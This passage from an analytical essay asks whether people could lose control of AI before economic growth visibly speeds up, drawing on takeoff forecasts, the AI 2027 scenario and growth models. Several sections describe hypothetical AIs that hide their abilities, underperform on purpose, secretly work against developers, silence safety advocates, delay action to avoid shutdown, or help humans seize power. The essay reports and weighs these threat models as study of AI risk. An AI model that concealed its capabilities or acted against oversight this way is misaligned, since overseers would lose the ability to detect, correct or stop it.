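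That still wouldn't show that people lose control. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that writers on catastrophic risk often confuse capability with power, and that an AI's effects depend largely on how people design the setting in which it operates. It rejects the idea of a critical point after which humanity can't stay in control. If so, the institutions that slow AI's spread would also limit what it could do to people, and growth might stay normal without a catastrophe. Yudkowsky would answer that the AI he fears doesn't wait for anyone to grant it power. Much of his disagreement with the sceptics is about whether an AI can in practice get around institutions that companies can't, and discussing precursors doesn't settle that.

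### Hidden abilities

Yudkowsky's other reason for expecting no warning is that an AI would choose what to show. Suppose an AI wants to act against its developers but can hide only 95% of what it is doing. It does nothing, because it expects them to catch it. It would act once it was sure of hiding everything, and the improvement needed to get from 95% to 100% may be small.

Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. It thinks it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, so its best plan is to lie low for a year. If it also pretends to be less intelligent than it is, economic growth over that year will be lower than its real abilities would allow.

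Developers may also hold back their technology. Yudkowsky imagines a team whose AI can design tiny factories that aren't yet good enough to prevent somebody else's AI from ending the world. The team waits because revealing the factories would attract unwelcome attention.

Concealment explains why an AI might give no sign of planning a takeover, but it explains normal growth less well. A hostile AI can hide its plans while doing excellent legal work, and it may want to, because useful systems get more computers, more access and more trust. It would have to underperform at ordinary work only if good work revealed how dangerous it was. Growth could also rise because rival companies would be selling less capable AI that had nothing to hide. So concealment mostly affects how soon people recognise the danger, and regulation is a stronger explanation for GDP staying on trend.

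Developers should also see earlier failures. Before an AI can hide 95% of its actions, they should catch one that can hide only 50% and misjudges its chances. Yudkowsky expects them to see an AI avoiding whatever they object to and conclude that it is well behaved. If they did realise what was happening, he thinks they would fail to fix it and somebody else would go ahead anyway. Both outcomes are possible, but they depend on how people behave, which continuity in the technology doesn't settle.

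### The stated probabilities

Neither side has treated the order as certain. The estimates below all use Christiano's test, which is whether output doubles over a four-year period before it doubles over a one-year period.

| Who and when | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 and late 2021 | about 30% for a fast takeoff |
| Yudkowsky, late 2021 | far less than 30% for a slow takeoff |
| Kokotajlo, late 2021 | about 85% for a fast takeoff |
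| Christiano, early 2023 | 40 to 50% for a fast takeoff |
| Kokotajlo, around the start of 2025 | fast, and looking more and more likely |

Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger wrote the entry for him, setting out what he took Yudkowsky's view to be, and Yudkowsky affirmed it. Bensinger reasoned that a slow takeoff requires many things to go a particular way. AI has to become good enough to double output before the world ends, but it must not lead to superintelligence within the next four years. Researchers have to choose to build it, businesses have to use it for a wide range of purposes, and regulators have to let them. Six independent conditions, each with an 80% chance, would all hold about 26% of the time. But these conditions aren't independent, because a world in which AI is very profitable is also one in which people build it, use it and press governments to allow it, so the true figure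 could be much higher.

Christiano gave his revised estimate in a comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, which argues that AI might have little effect on GDP until just before it transforms everything, even if the technology improves gradually. His reply turned partly on how quickly AI's output was multiplying each year. He moved from 30% to somewhere between 40 and 50%, but said that almost all of his probability for a fast takeoff was now on worlds close to the boundary. For sudden leaps of the kind Bensinger had compared to "teleportation", his probability had kept falling and was below 10%. (In late 2021 he had given 10 to 20% to the kind of world Yudkowsky imagines.)

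Suppose output grows by 80% over four years and then doubles in the fifth. Takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, because output didn't double in the first four years. But growth in those years averaged about 16% a year, far above the 9% that Kokotajlo had in mind. So in most of Christiano's fast takeoffs, people would still get some warning from growth. His move toward even odds brought him much closer to Kokotajlo on whether takeoff will be fast by this test than on whether people will lose control while growth looks normal.

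Also in 2023, Christiano proposed a way to tell the two views apart in advance. On his view, general AI systems should be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth explodes. He took the rival view to be that this revenue could peak anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. By his estimate, AI revenue was reaching about $1 billion that year, which ruled out the first two steps and so should have shifted the odds by a factor of 1.5 toward a slow takeoff. At $100 billion, four steps would be ruled out and the factor would be 3.

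The arithmetic is right if fast takeoff implies that spread of outcomes, but a critic pointed out that it needn't. Someone who thinks a future kind of AI will take off suddenly may have no view about how much today's kind will earn first, just as you can't work out how fast tritium decays from the law of conservation of energy. Such a person could have expected present-day AI to earn hundreds of billions all along. Revenue in the tens of trillions would be much harder to reconcile with a fast takeoff, and Christiano said it would make a slow takeoff very likely.

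The later comments suggest that much of the remaining disagreement is about dates. Just after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, Kokotajlo replied to someone who thought a slow takeoff had already begun. He expected superintelligence within a few years and thought world output would double in a year or less once it existed. On that timeline, weaker AI would have too little time to spread through the economy and double output first. In the 2025 interview that Rodriguez summarises, Kokotajlo describes AI automating AI research, becoming superintelligent, and only then building a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories. In this account, explosive growth comes after the AI that could take over.

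Christiano accepts the link between the date of transformative AI and the speed of takeoff. In 2021 he said he wouldn't put much stock in his prediction if AI were already transforming the solar system by 2025. In an early 2023 comment he wrote that a slow takeoff is hard to imagine mainly for people who can't picture transformative AI arriving in the 2030s instead of the 2020s, and he considered the 2030s most likely. World output has kept growing at close to 3% a year. If it doubled during 2028, a slow takeoff would require it to have already doubled between the start of 2024 and the end of 2027. After three years of 3% growth, that would take growth of about 83% in 2027 alone. So anyone who expects a one-year doubling that soon has to expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, however gradual they think progress in AI will be.

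## Scenarios in which control is lost while growth looks normal

Kokotajlo listed eight ways people could lose control of the future while the economy was still growing at 3%, plus a ninth entry for any he had missed. Output might not have risen beforehand for several reasons. The AI may be too expensive or too secret for most companies to use. It may need to do only one fairly small thing, such as winning an argument. Or AI research may move so fast that products can't keep up.

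### Capable AI that few people can use

An AI can cost far too much for ordinary work and still be worth the price to someone who wants power. In Kokotajlo's example, an AI behind a political faction costs a million dollars a day, or about $42,000 an hour. If it works at human speed, its price has to fall more than 800-fold before it can compete with a $50-an-hour office worker.

That could happen quickly, though. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop, cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of ability falls about fifty-fold a year. At that rate, the faction's AI would be cheap enough for office work after about 21 months. High cost could therefore give a faction a lead of a year or two, which is long enough to win an election or stage a coup, but it wouldn't hold growth down for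 a decade.

Governments might also keep strong AI to themselves. Kokotajlo imagines a cold war between superpowers in which most of the best AI research isn't for sale, so growth stays normal even though the technology could speed it up. Hoarding AI this way would remove a possible warning sign and leave a few officials in charge of systems that outsiders can't inspect, though it wouldn't by itself take control away from people.

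Rivalry could also push governments to deploy AI rather than hoard it. Alexander (2025), in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, considers a race in which full automation brings growth of 50% a year and half-hearted automation brings 25%. He thinks a country that delayed by more than about a year would be committing slow suicide. He also expects hacking to be one of the first AI skills to matter between states, and a government can use it without selling anything. So hoarding seems most plausible for a few months or for particular abilities, and much less plausible for keeping a whole technology out of the economy for ten years.

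### Routes that need only a small effect

An unaligned AI could win without running the world. Kokotajlo argues that once it can stop its opponents from interfering, the passage of time favors it. In 2020 he described those opponents as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who write blog posts. Competition between AIs wouldn't necessarily help people, because all unaligned AIs share an interest in silencing human safety advocates.

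An AI could take control even if opposition to it grows. In *AI 2027*, Congress issues subpoenas and European leaders demand a pause, but the AI still gets its way because a committee of ten people makes the decision. How hard the opposition is to neutralise depends less on how many people object than on how many can stop the project. If courts, legislatures and rival companies could all stop it, an AI would have to persuade many more people.

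Kokotajlo's persuasion route, in which AI tools ruin public debate, is more diffuse. It fits easily with ordinary growth, since an economy can grow normally through years of poisonous politics. But societies have sometimes recovered from bad periods of propaganda, so it is hard to call this a point of no return until it is clear that they can't recover this time.

Destroying civilisation might also be easier than making it grow faster. Kokotajlo wrote that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could speed up world growth. "Dozens" looks too high, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and even a large nuclear war might leave survivors, but the asymmetry is real. An AI might destroy civilisation if it expected other systems with opposite aims to replace it, or it might threaten to do so as blackmail. People could also cause a catastrophe, by accident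 or on purpose, once the means had spread widely enough. This route doesn't require an AI that can govern afterwards. But the ability to destroy has existed for decades without anyone using it to the full, so we can't infer much about how likely this route is from ability alone.

### Research that outruns products

In another of Kokotajlo's routes, AI improves the tools for research and development, and those tools improve AI. Suppose a new model takes three years to raise growth noticeably, and developers finish a better one every six months. By the time the first model has noticeably raised growth, developers have finished their seventh. If any of the later models can bring about a point of no return quickly, people lose control while growth statistics still reflect only the effects of a much weaker system.

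He calls this a "sonic boom", and it is the route that *AI 2027* develops most fully. It requires only that the gap between generations of AI be much shorter than the deployment lag, so it could happen even without slow companies or secretive governments. The route fails if better AI also shortens the lag, for instance by integrating itself into each company, because then the seventh model might start raising output within weeks.

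### People who use AI to seize power

The AI in these scenarios doesn't need aims of its own. In Kokotajlo's fairly mild 2020 version, a company or government project that dismisses the risk of AI uses its latest systems to win the argument about safety. He could imagine more sinister versions but thought them less likely. By 2025, he and his colleagues took those versions seriously enough to add an appendix on power grabs.

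In one scenario, a president or chief executive works through institutions, replacing subordinates with AIs that are loyal to him personally. He also gets better political advice than anyone has had before and denies it to his rivals. In a military scenario, robots become stronger than the human army, so it no longer matters whether soldiers would refuse an illegal order. Both scenarios require someone to control the AIs beforehand. The leader might control them openly through the chain of command, or a few insiders might train a secret loyalty into the AIs, which then pass it on to the next generation of AIs.

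The institutional version would hardly affect output. Replacing 10,000 officials with AI changes who runs a state long before it affects the country's output. Factories have to build a robot army, and military purchases count toward GDP, but the amounts needn't be large. If a country spends 3% of its output on its military and doubles that within a year without cutting anything else, its growth rises by three percentage points. If it accounts for a quarter of world output, world growth rises by less than one point.

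In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which publishes career advice and a podcast on global problems, Kokotajlo said AI makes this kind of seizure easier. Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, but whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans". If one to five companies each run a million copies of a few top systems, he said, about ten minds could end up deciding almost everything.

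The same property could protect people, because if developers can make AIs loyal to a person, they can very likely make them loyal to the law, as Kokotajlo and colleagues point out. Soldiers sometimes join coups, but developers could train a military AI to refuse, or to stay out of any constitutional dispute. Companies could also give many groups access to the same abilities and let many people monitor the most powerful uses. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect some powerful people to resist such measures and don't predict who will win. Using loyal AI to seize power may be the least technically demanding route, since it works with AI that does exactly what its owner asks.

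### Two cases in which takeoff speed and growth come apart

Kokotajlo also wrote two short scenarios to show that growth can mislead people about the speed of takeoff as well as its date. He wants "slow takeoff" to describe the period just before the first major point of no return. Takeoff is slower to the extent that:

- people see smaller AI failures first and can learn from them;
- the leading AIs differ from one another;
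- many people are worried about the risk;
- several projects share the lead;
- the world has already become strange.

In one scenario, takeoff is slow in this sense but growth speeds up suddenly. New technology takes several years to spread, while a deceptive AI needs much less time to neutralise its opponents. Weaker AI is already "incredibly profitable", everyone is alarmed, and there have been plenty of warning failures, but people still pass the point of no return while world growth is 3%. Research then speeds up so much that far more powerful machines exist by the time robots and self-driving cars are widespread enough to affect growth. Growth therefore jumps from 3% to 300% without a period at around 30%.

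The other scenario reverses this. A government takes over the country's major computing centres, joins forces with a leading technology company and scales up existing designs until it has a human-level AI. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is worse than people at recognising and handling objects, but better at science, poetry and predicting what people will do. It is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and the point of no return soon passes. Yet world output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one, because the AI is too expensive to transform the economy at once and its builders have to acquire more computing power. The AI may also have won the government over by persuading it that certain restrictions would keep the AI safe, which the AI then has to work around.

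At $10,000 an hour, one copy of this AI running around the clock would cost about $88 million a year. A thousand copies would cost $88 billion, or less than 0.1% of world output. A government could easily afford that many to run a political campaign, and nobody would see the effect in growth figures. But the high price doesn't explain a long slow phase very well. If the price fell fifty-fold each year, it would drop to $50 an hour in about 16 months, so most of the delay would have to come from the restrictions and the shortage of computing power.

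People lose control before growth speeds up in both scenarios, but the labels they get under Christiano's test are misleading. The first counts as a fast takeoff although people had years of warning, and the second counts as slow although a single secretive project overtook everybody else. Both scenarios are coherent, which is enough for Kokotajlo to show that the two ideas of takeoff speed are different. He grants that they are probably correlated in practice, though not very strongly.

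### The economy in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a much longer test of the same idea. The AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo runs, published it in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each AI to help build the next. By March 2027 its Agent-3 is better than any human programmer. Agent-4, which arrives in September, secretly works against the company. Researchers find evidence of this but no proof, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests instead of people's. The table follows the ending in which the race continues.

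| When | The economy | Leading company's revenue | Who has control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | AI agents are impressive but unreliable | $14 billion for the year | People |
| Late 2026 | Share prices are up 30% on the year; junior programmers struggle to find work | $35 or 45 billion for the year | People |
| March to June 2027 | The best models stay inside the company, so they cost few people their jobs | Rising toward $100 billion a year | People, though most of OpenBrain's researchers can no longer contribute much |
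| July 2027 | A cheaper model goes on sale; hiring of new programmers almost stops | About $100 billion a year | People |
| October 2027 | AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024; unemployment is up 1%, within its historic range | $140 billion for 2027 as a whole | The committee, which relies heavily on Agent-4 |
| December 2027 | "GDP is ballooning" | Included in the 2027 total | Probably the last month in which people could have kept control |
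| 2028 | Growth is "stratospheric"; factories make a million robots a month by the end of the year | No forecast | Agent-5, whose recommendations officials almost always accept |
| 2029 | Robot factories spread around the world; most people live on a basic income | No forecast | AI systems, though human leaders still go through the motions |
| Mid-2030 | Robot factories need the land where people live | No forecast | AI systems, which kill almost everyone |

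The web edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's 2026 revenue at $35 billion, while the project's accompanying *Compute Forecast* puts it at $45 billion. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on parts of the scenario, concluded that OpenAI could reach a yearly revenue rate of $100 billion by mid-2027 only if a huge new business in AI agents supplied two thirds of it.

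As the scenario is worded, people lose control in December 2027, when GDP is already ballooning, so they do not lose it before growth rises measurably. They lose it before growth becomes stratospheric in 2028, but well after AI has had a large economic effect, since by October AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. The open takeover comes later still, after at least two years of explosive growth.

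The answer changes if the point of no return is in October. Kokotajlo defines that point as when people working to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so, and after the 6–4 vote the worried researchers "have no recourse but to cross their fingers". Growth is probably still ordinary then, since unemployment is within its normal range and economists can't agree on what AI is doing to jobs. But October may be too early, because the committee could in principle vote again, and even in December people could probably still have switched the AI off if they had tried.

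Official statistics would have helped little in either month, because the United States normally publishes its first estimate of fourth-quarter output in late January. A boom that began in November or December would also barely change the growth figure for all of 2027.

The December boom may be the least convincing part of the scenario's economics. OpenBrain's revenue rises by about $95 billion between 2026 and 2027, roughly 0.3% of American output, so most of the boom has to come from other companies, largely within weeks of Agent-5's arrival in November. In his own essay, Alexander instead imagines a data centre full of superintelligences at this stage "in a world which is otherwise unchanged", possibly without even very good AI products for consumers, because companies would rather use their computing power to make AI smarter. If his description is closer to the truth, humans lose control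 several months before growth speeds up, which fits Kokotajlo's 2020 argument better than the December boom does.

In the alternative ending, the committee votes to slow down, researchers shut Agent-4 down and build safer systems, and control stays with people, specifically a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials. Growth in that ending is also "stratospheric" by October 2028, and Kokotajlo and colleagues use the same sentence about growth and tax revenue in both endings. Someone looking only at GDP in late 2028 couldn't tell whether people had kept control or lost it the year before.

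*AI 2027* gives no table of growth rates for either ending, but an appendix gives the acceleration as about one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly thirty-fold. If output used to double every twenty years, it would then double about every seven and a half months, or triple each year. Takeoff in the scenario is therefore almost certainly fast by Christiano's test.

### Later revisions and the weight of a scenario

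The dates have moved several times since publication. In a note added to the web edition in November 2025, the AI Futures Project explained that 2027 had been the single most likely year for human-level AI and that its forecasters' median dates were somewhat later. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

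In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead judged that progress was running at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. They said they had wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects into one national effort by then, and that their largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. Their forecasts assume that progress is as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude any delay that governments impose.

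A somewhat slower pace hardly changes the order of events. At 75% speed, the nine months between Agent-3 and the last chance to keep control become twelve, which gives companies little extra time to reorganise. It matters more that the forecasting model now allows for the time needed to train new systems, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely and leaves more time for growth to come first. Lifland adjusts towards faster takeoffs because he expects AI to automate chip production and much of the economy during takeoff. If he is right, the automation that speeds up takeoff would also raise output.

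In the same year, the AI Futures Project wrote a scenario with nearly the opposite order. *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks governments should do, not what it predicts they will do. The United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Explosive growth comes years before superintelligence because governments hold back the most capable systems while companies use slightly weaker ones. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a summary of the plan, reports GDP growth of about 85% by 2032–33. If that is a yearly rate, output would double over four years even if it had grown only 3% in each of the previous three, so takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test.

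A scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent. *AI 2027* does this better than a list of routes because it had to specify, month by month, who knew what, who could object and what the AI still lacked. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. But added detail makes a scenario less probable, even as it makes it more vivid. Estimating the probability that control is lost before growth speeds up would mean considering every other scenario in which events happen in that order, and nobody has a complete list of those.

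A scenario can show which assumptions determine whether loss of control or faster growth comes first. *AI 2027* has AI go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything within a year, but it treats a pace up to five times slower as plausible. Five years would be long enough for Agent-3 and its rivals to spread through much of the economy, and growth would probably rise well before anyone built Agent-5. The order also depends on OpenBrain keeping Agent-2 and the full version of Agent-3 to itself. If the company needed the money, or a government insisted on public release, growth could speed up first even with the same technology.

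### Would a takeover need its own economy first?

The most serious material objection is that an AI has to keep control after seizing it. An AI runs on chips and electricity, which depend on human technicians, miners and truck drivers. To do without these workers, it needs robots that can maintain power stations and make more robots. Building those robots is a form of economic growth, so on this argument growth has to speed up before any lasting takeover.

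In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander argues that superintelligences would want to automate the economy quickly whether or not they were aligned. Aligned ones would do it to cure diseases and create wealth, and unaligned ones to build an industrial base so that they could kill everyone "without the lights going out". In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 likewise could plausibly stage an open coup in December 2027 but decides against it, because people still have the physical advantage and might shut it down. It waits more than two years, until the robot economy covers much of the planet.

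Kokotajlo and colleagues broadly agree with the research group Forethought's account of an "industrial explosion", in which robots and factories produce ever more robots and factories. A modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and they suppose that a fully robotic economy could double about as quickly. American factories make about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of those factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. Alexander's precedent is Willow Run, which was producing a bomber an hour three years after the American government asked Ford to build the factory. The scenario assumes that superintelligence could manage a similar conversion in one year, though Alexander admits he finds this hard to believe.

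The objection is strong against the idea of an AI that wipes out humanity while the economy looks the same as it does today. It is weaker against Kokotajlo's claim about growth, because an industrial base can get quite large before it raises world growth much. Suppose a robot economy starts at 0.1% of world output and doubles every year while everything else grows at 3%. World growth doesn't pass 5% until the sixth year, when the robots produce more than 3% of world output, roughly as much as Britain. It doesn't pass 9% until the eighth. Converting existing factories might not raise output at first, since each robot would be made in place of a car. But a robot economy the size of Britain's might not be able to supply itself. Britain can't make all its own advanced chips, and in *AI 2027* the robot economy at first depends on shipments from the human one.

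The main reply is that an AI may not need robots to stay in control, because it could use people. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, telling them how to build each part of a factory. They work willingly because the pay is very good. An AI that had captured a government would inherit its power stations, tax revenue and a functioning workforce. A human group that seized power with AI's help would inherit the same things and have even less reason to build a robot economy first.

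This reply depends on what counts as losing control. An AI that relies on human workers arguably hasn't taken over irreversibly, because they could in principle stop working. But a general strike would require people to know they had a reason to strike and to be able to organise. In *AI 2027*, the workers are prosperous, the press is friendly to the AI, and the few remaining critics aren't taken seriously. The workers could still physically withhold their labour, but this gives them no political influence. That may well be a point of no return, though the AI's control is less secure than if it owned the power stations and the robots that repair them.

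When an AI would act also depends on how patient it is. Agent-5 waits because a delay of a few years matters very little to it compared with the risk of failure. An AI that expected its developers to replace it next month, or that had a strong rival, might take the risk of acting early with whatever human help it could get. One that didn't care about its own survival wouldn't need an economy at all. The self-sufficiency objection is therefore strongest against a patient AI that wants to live without people, but such an AI is also the most likely to have gained effective control long before it reveals its intentions.

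### Strong growth while human influence fades

All the routes so far keep growth normal for at least part of the time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a way of losing control that is equally possible with normal growth or a boom. Markets, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions lose a major reason to respond to what people want. This could happen without any AI plotting against people or any identifiable date of takeover.

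Growth could hide this. Suppose output grows by 15% a year for ten years while the share that goes to wages falls from 60% to 10%. Output roughly quadruples, but total wages fall by about a third. A basic income or something similar might replace the lost wages, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them.

The more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* comes close to this. By 2029, almost all government revenue is on track to come from AI companies, and Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the situation to a poor country with giant oil fields. People are comfortable and the AIs are obedient, but a tiny group controls the AIs. Because the economy would run equally well without the citizens, whether they keep any real influence depends on how that group behaves.

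If anything, gradual disempowerment fits the view that growth speeds up before people lose control, since AI can replace most workers only by spreading widely, and that would normally raise output. But it still undermines the hope behind the growth criterion. In Christiano's picture, people have several years of rapid growth in which to notice that something is happening and respond. In this scenario they do notice, but the changes look good to them because they include new medicines, full treasuries and rising share prices. The signs of trouble would be in who receives the income and whether governments still change course when voters object, and both can get worse in a year of record growth.

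## What growth models imply about the order

Growth models show how large AI's share of the economy has to be, and how quickly it has to rise, before growth speeds up. In the simplest model, which Christiano gave in his comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output H plus AI output A.

### Human output plus AI output

Suppose human output H stays at 100 and AI output A triples every year. Total output doubles within a year if 100 + 3A = 2(100 + A), so the first one-year doubling starts when A reaches 100, which is when AI produces as much as people do. If A grows tenfold a year, the condition becomes 100 + 10A = 2(100 + A), and the doubling starts when A is only 12.5.

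| Year | A, tripling | Total | Growth | A, growing tenfold | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | | 0.001 | 100.0 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% | 0.01 | 100.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% | 0.1 | 100.1 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% | 1.25 | 101.3 | 1% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 12.5 | 112.5 | 11% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% | 125 | 225 | 100% |

When A triples, total output almost doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling. If human output also grows by 3% a year, total output more than doubles, from about 90 to 197, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. When A grows tenfold, total output rises by only about a quarter over those four years, even with 3% growth in human output, so takeoff is fast.

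With H growing at 3% a year, the boundary between slow and fast is at A growing about 3.2-fold a year. If A only doubles each year, total output never doubles within a year, because the human part grows too slowly. Christiano thought in early 2023 that AI output was growing more than threefold a year, which helps explain why he put so much probability near the boundary.

The sum also gives the size at which AI becomes visible in growth figures. If A triples in a year, AI adds 2A to output, which is 2A/(H + A) of the total. For that to be one percentage point, A has to be about 0.5% of H, or about $500 billion a year in a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. A smaller AI sector adds less than a point, which ordinary variation in world growth can easily hide. Christiano guessed in 2023 that AI revenue was in the billions and growing two- to fourfold a year. If it starts at $5 billion and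 triples every year, it reaches $500 billion in a little over four years.

This calculation doesn't depend on how capable the best AI is. In *AI 2027*, the leading company earns $140 billion, about 0.14% of world output, in the year when people lose control of AI. Even if that revenue then tripled, it would add less than 0.3 percentage points to world growth.

If A triples each year, people get a fair amount of warning once AI is large enough to show up in growth. The year in which growth reaches the 9% that Kokotajlo had in mind starts when A is about 3% of H, less than two years after AI first adds a full percentage point to growth. The one-year doubling starts about three years later. If A grows tenfold each year, only two years pass between AI first adding a full point and the start of the doubling.

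An A of 3% is also about $3 trillion. Davidson estimates a 15% chance that AI able to disempower humanity will exist before AI adds that much to the economy. If AI output triples each year, the year of 9% growth starts almost exactly when AI output reaches $3 trillion, so the chance that such AI comes before the end of that year isn't much higher than 15%. If AI output grows more slowly, 9% growth comes later and the chance is higher.

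AI research could speed up while A is still too small to see. Christiano noted that only a small minority of people work on AI research, whereas almost all AI systems might. If half of AI's output went into AI research, progress would speed up significantly once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. Five million workers are about 0.14% of the world's workforce, well below the 0.5% threshold. But Christiano expected AI researchers to earn at least ten times typical wages. At ten times typical wages, the same work would be worth about 1.4% of H, above the threshold. He concluded that takeoff might well be fast by some reasonable measures of output and slow by others.

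By this calculation, Kokotajlo's scenario, in which growth jumps from 3% to 300%, looks demanding. For growth to jump that much in one year, A would have to rise from about 1 to about 300. Chip production can't rise 300-fold in a year, so most of the increase would have to come from better AI or from companies switching chips from research to paid work. That could happen after an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory, but slow deployment alone wouldn't produce it.

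### How bottlenecks slow growth

AI is not yet a perfect substitute for people, which makes takeoff more gradual in two ways. While AI can do only part of a job, it makes the people who do the rest more productive, so total output exceeds H + A and growth starts to rise sooner. Later, the work that still needs people limits output, however much AI there is. Christiano put perhaps a 30% chance on one such limitation, AI's difficulty with long tasks, being enough alone to make takeoff unambiguously slow. Another participant in the discussion of *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* thought people and AI would complement each other so little that forecasters could ignore the effect, but agreed that a slow takeoff would be likely if the effect were large enough to matter.

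Christiano listed other drags. The stock of machines and buildings grows more slowly than the supply of AI labour. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the rate of discovery, partly because they also need computers for their experiments. And AI investment had been growing quickly from a small base, a pace that is harder to keep up once companies are spending hundreds of billions.

Economists usually model bottlenecks by dividing work into tasks and specifying how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, so as one task gets cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and the tasks that remain expensive account for more of the economy. These shifts are called "Baumol effects".

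Suppose AI takes over a share x of all tasks and the displaced workers move to the rest. Each remaining task then gets more workers, so total output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x) if AI increases output on its own tasks by the same factor. More AI raises output further, but even unlimited AI can't raise it by more than a factor of 1/(1 − x)^(1/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is less than 1.

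| Share of tasks automated | Output if AI just keeps pace | Output with unlimited AI, σ = 1/2 | Output with unlimited AI, σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.9 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times |

These limits apply to the level of output, so output can still grow very rapidly before it reaches them. If output quadruples over four years, it grows by 41% a year. So bottlenecks keep growth ordinary only if automation is slow, if the bottlenecks are much tighter than in the table, or if the displaced workers don't find other useful work. In the extreme case, AI only matches the output of the people it replaces and they stay idle, so output doesn't rise at all.

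### Davidson's compute-centric model

The calculation takes the growth of AI output as given. In the model that Open Philanthropy published in 2023, Davidson tried to derive the speed of AI progress from investment and research. He measures progress by "effective compute", the amount of computation in the largest training run multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His key assumption is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. This figure was a guess, and he thought anything from ten to 100 million times was plausible.

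He then calculated how long it would take to cross that gap. In his full model, it takes about 12 years if rising human investment is the only driver. It takes about five years if partly capable AI also speeds up research and raises GDP, which pays for larger training runs. When he varied the uncertain inputs, the median was about three years.

Davidson's own probabilities, which also allow for things the model leaves out, are spread widely around that median. He gave a 20% chance that AI would go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks within about ten months, and a 20% chance that it would take more than ten years. He counts AI as able to do a task if companies could adapt their work to use it within a year. So in the fastest fifth of cases, AI could become able to do all cognitive work before companies had finished adapting to AI that could do a fifth of it, and growth statistics would give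 almost no warning.

The model leaves out deployment lags, so it is more reliable for what Davidson calls capability takeoff than for impact takeoff. Lags can make AI's impact grow either more gradually or more abruptly than its abilities. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a case of abrupt impact, in which more advanced AI spreads faster than earlier versions did.

Davidson's model does include a bottleneck in physical capital. Building a house takes materials and equipment as well as thought, so some tasks in the model require machines and other equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson guessed that if AI could do unlimited amounts of all cognitive work but the stock of capital stayed the same, GDP would rise about sixfold (the full report puts this at about fourfold) and research on computer hardware would speed up about a hundredfold. He calls these figures a wild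 guess, but if the difference between them is even roughly right, AI research could speed up much more than the rest of the economy, even without regulation or secrecy widening the gap.

Davidson's best guess about growth itself was close to the boundary of Christiano's test. He expected a couple of successive doubling times to each shrink by a factor of three or four, and later ones by a factor of slightly less than two. He also gave more than a 20% chance that one would shrink by a factor of more than eight.

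The model's median date for AI able to do all cognitive tasks was 2043, which looks late after the progress since 2023. In Davidson's framework, AI that is easier to develop also brings a faster takeoff, because the effective compute gap developers must cross during takeoff can't be larger than the total required for such AI, and they can still cross some of it quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips. So if such AI arrives well before 2043, the three-year median for takeoff is probably too long, and growth has less time to speed up first.

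### GATE

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI that links AI development to the whole economy. Investment pays for chips, better chip designs and better algorithms, all of which increase the supply of AI labour. AI labour then automates tasks, and the extra output can pay for more investment. The most important assumption is that AI labour can grow much faster than the human workforce. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.6.

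With the default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to automate about 50 to 70% of tasks. These results surprised Potlogea and Ho, who had expected Baumol effects to slow growth more.

Another run of GATE adds three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers never move to other tasks. Even with all three, when AI has automated 40% of tasks, the world economy grows 12% a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. This is probably GATE's most useful result for the order of events, because growth is above Kokotajlo's 9% while people still do most tasks.

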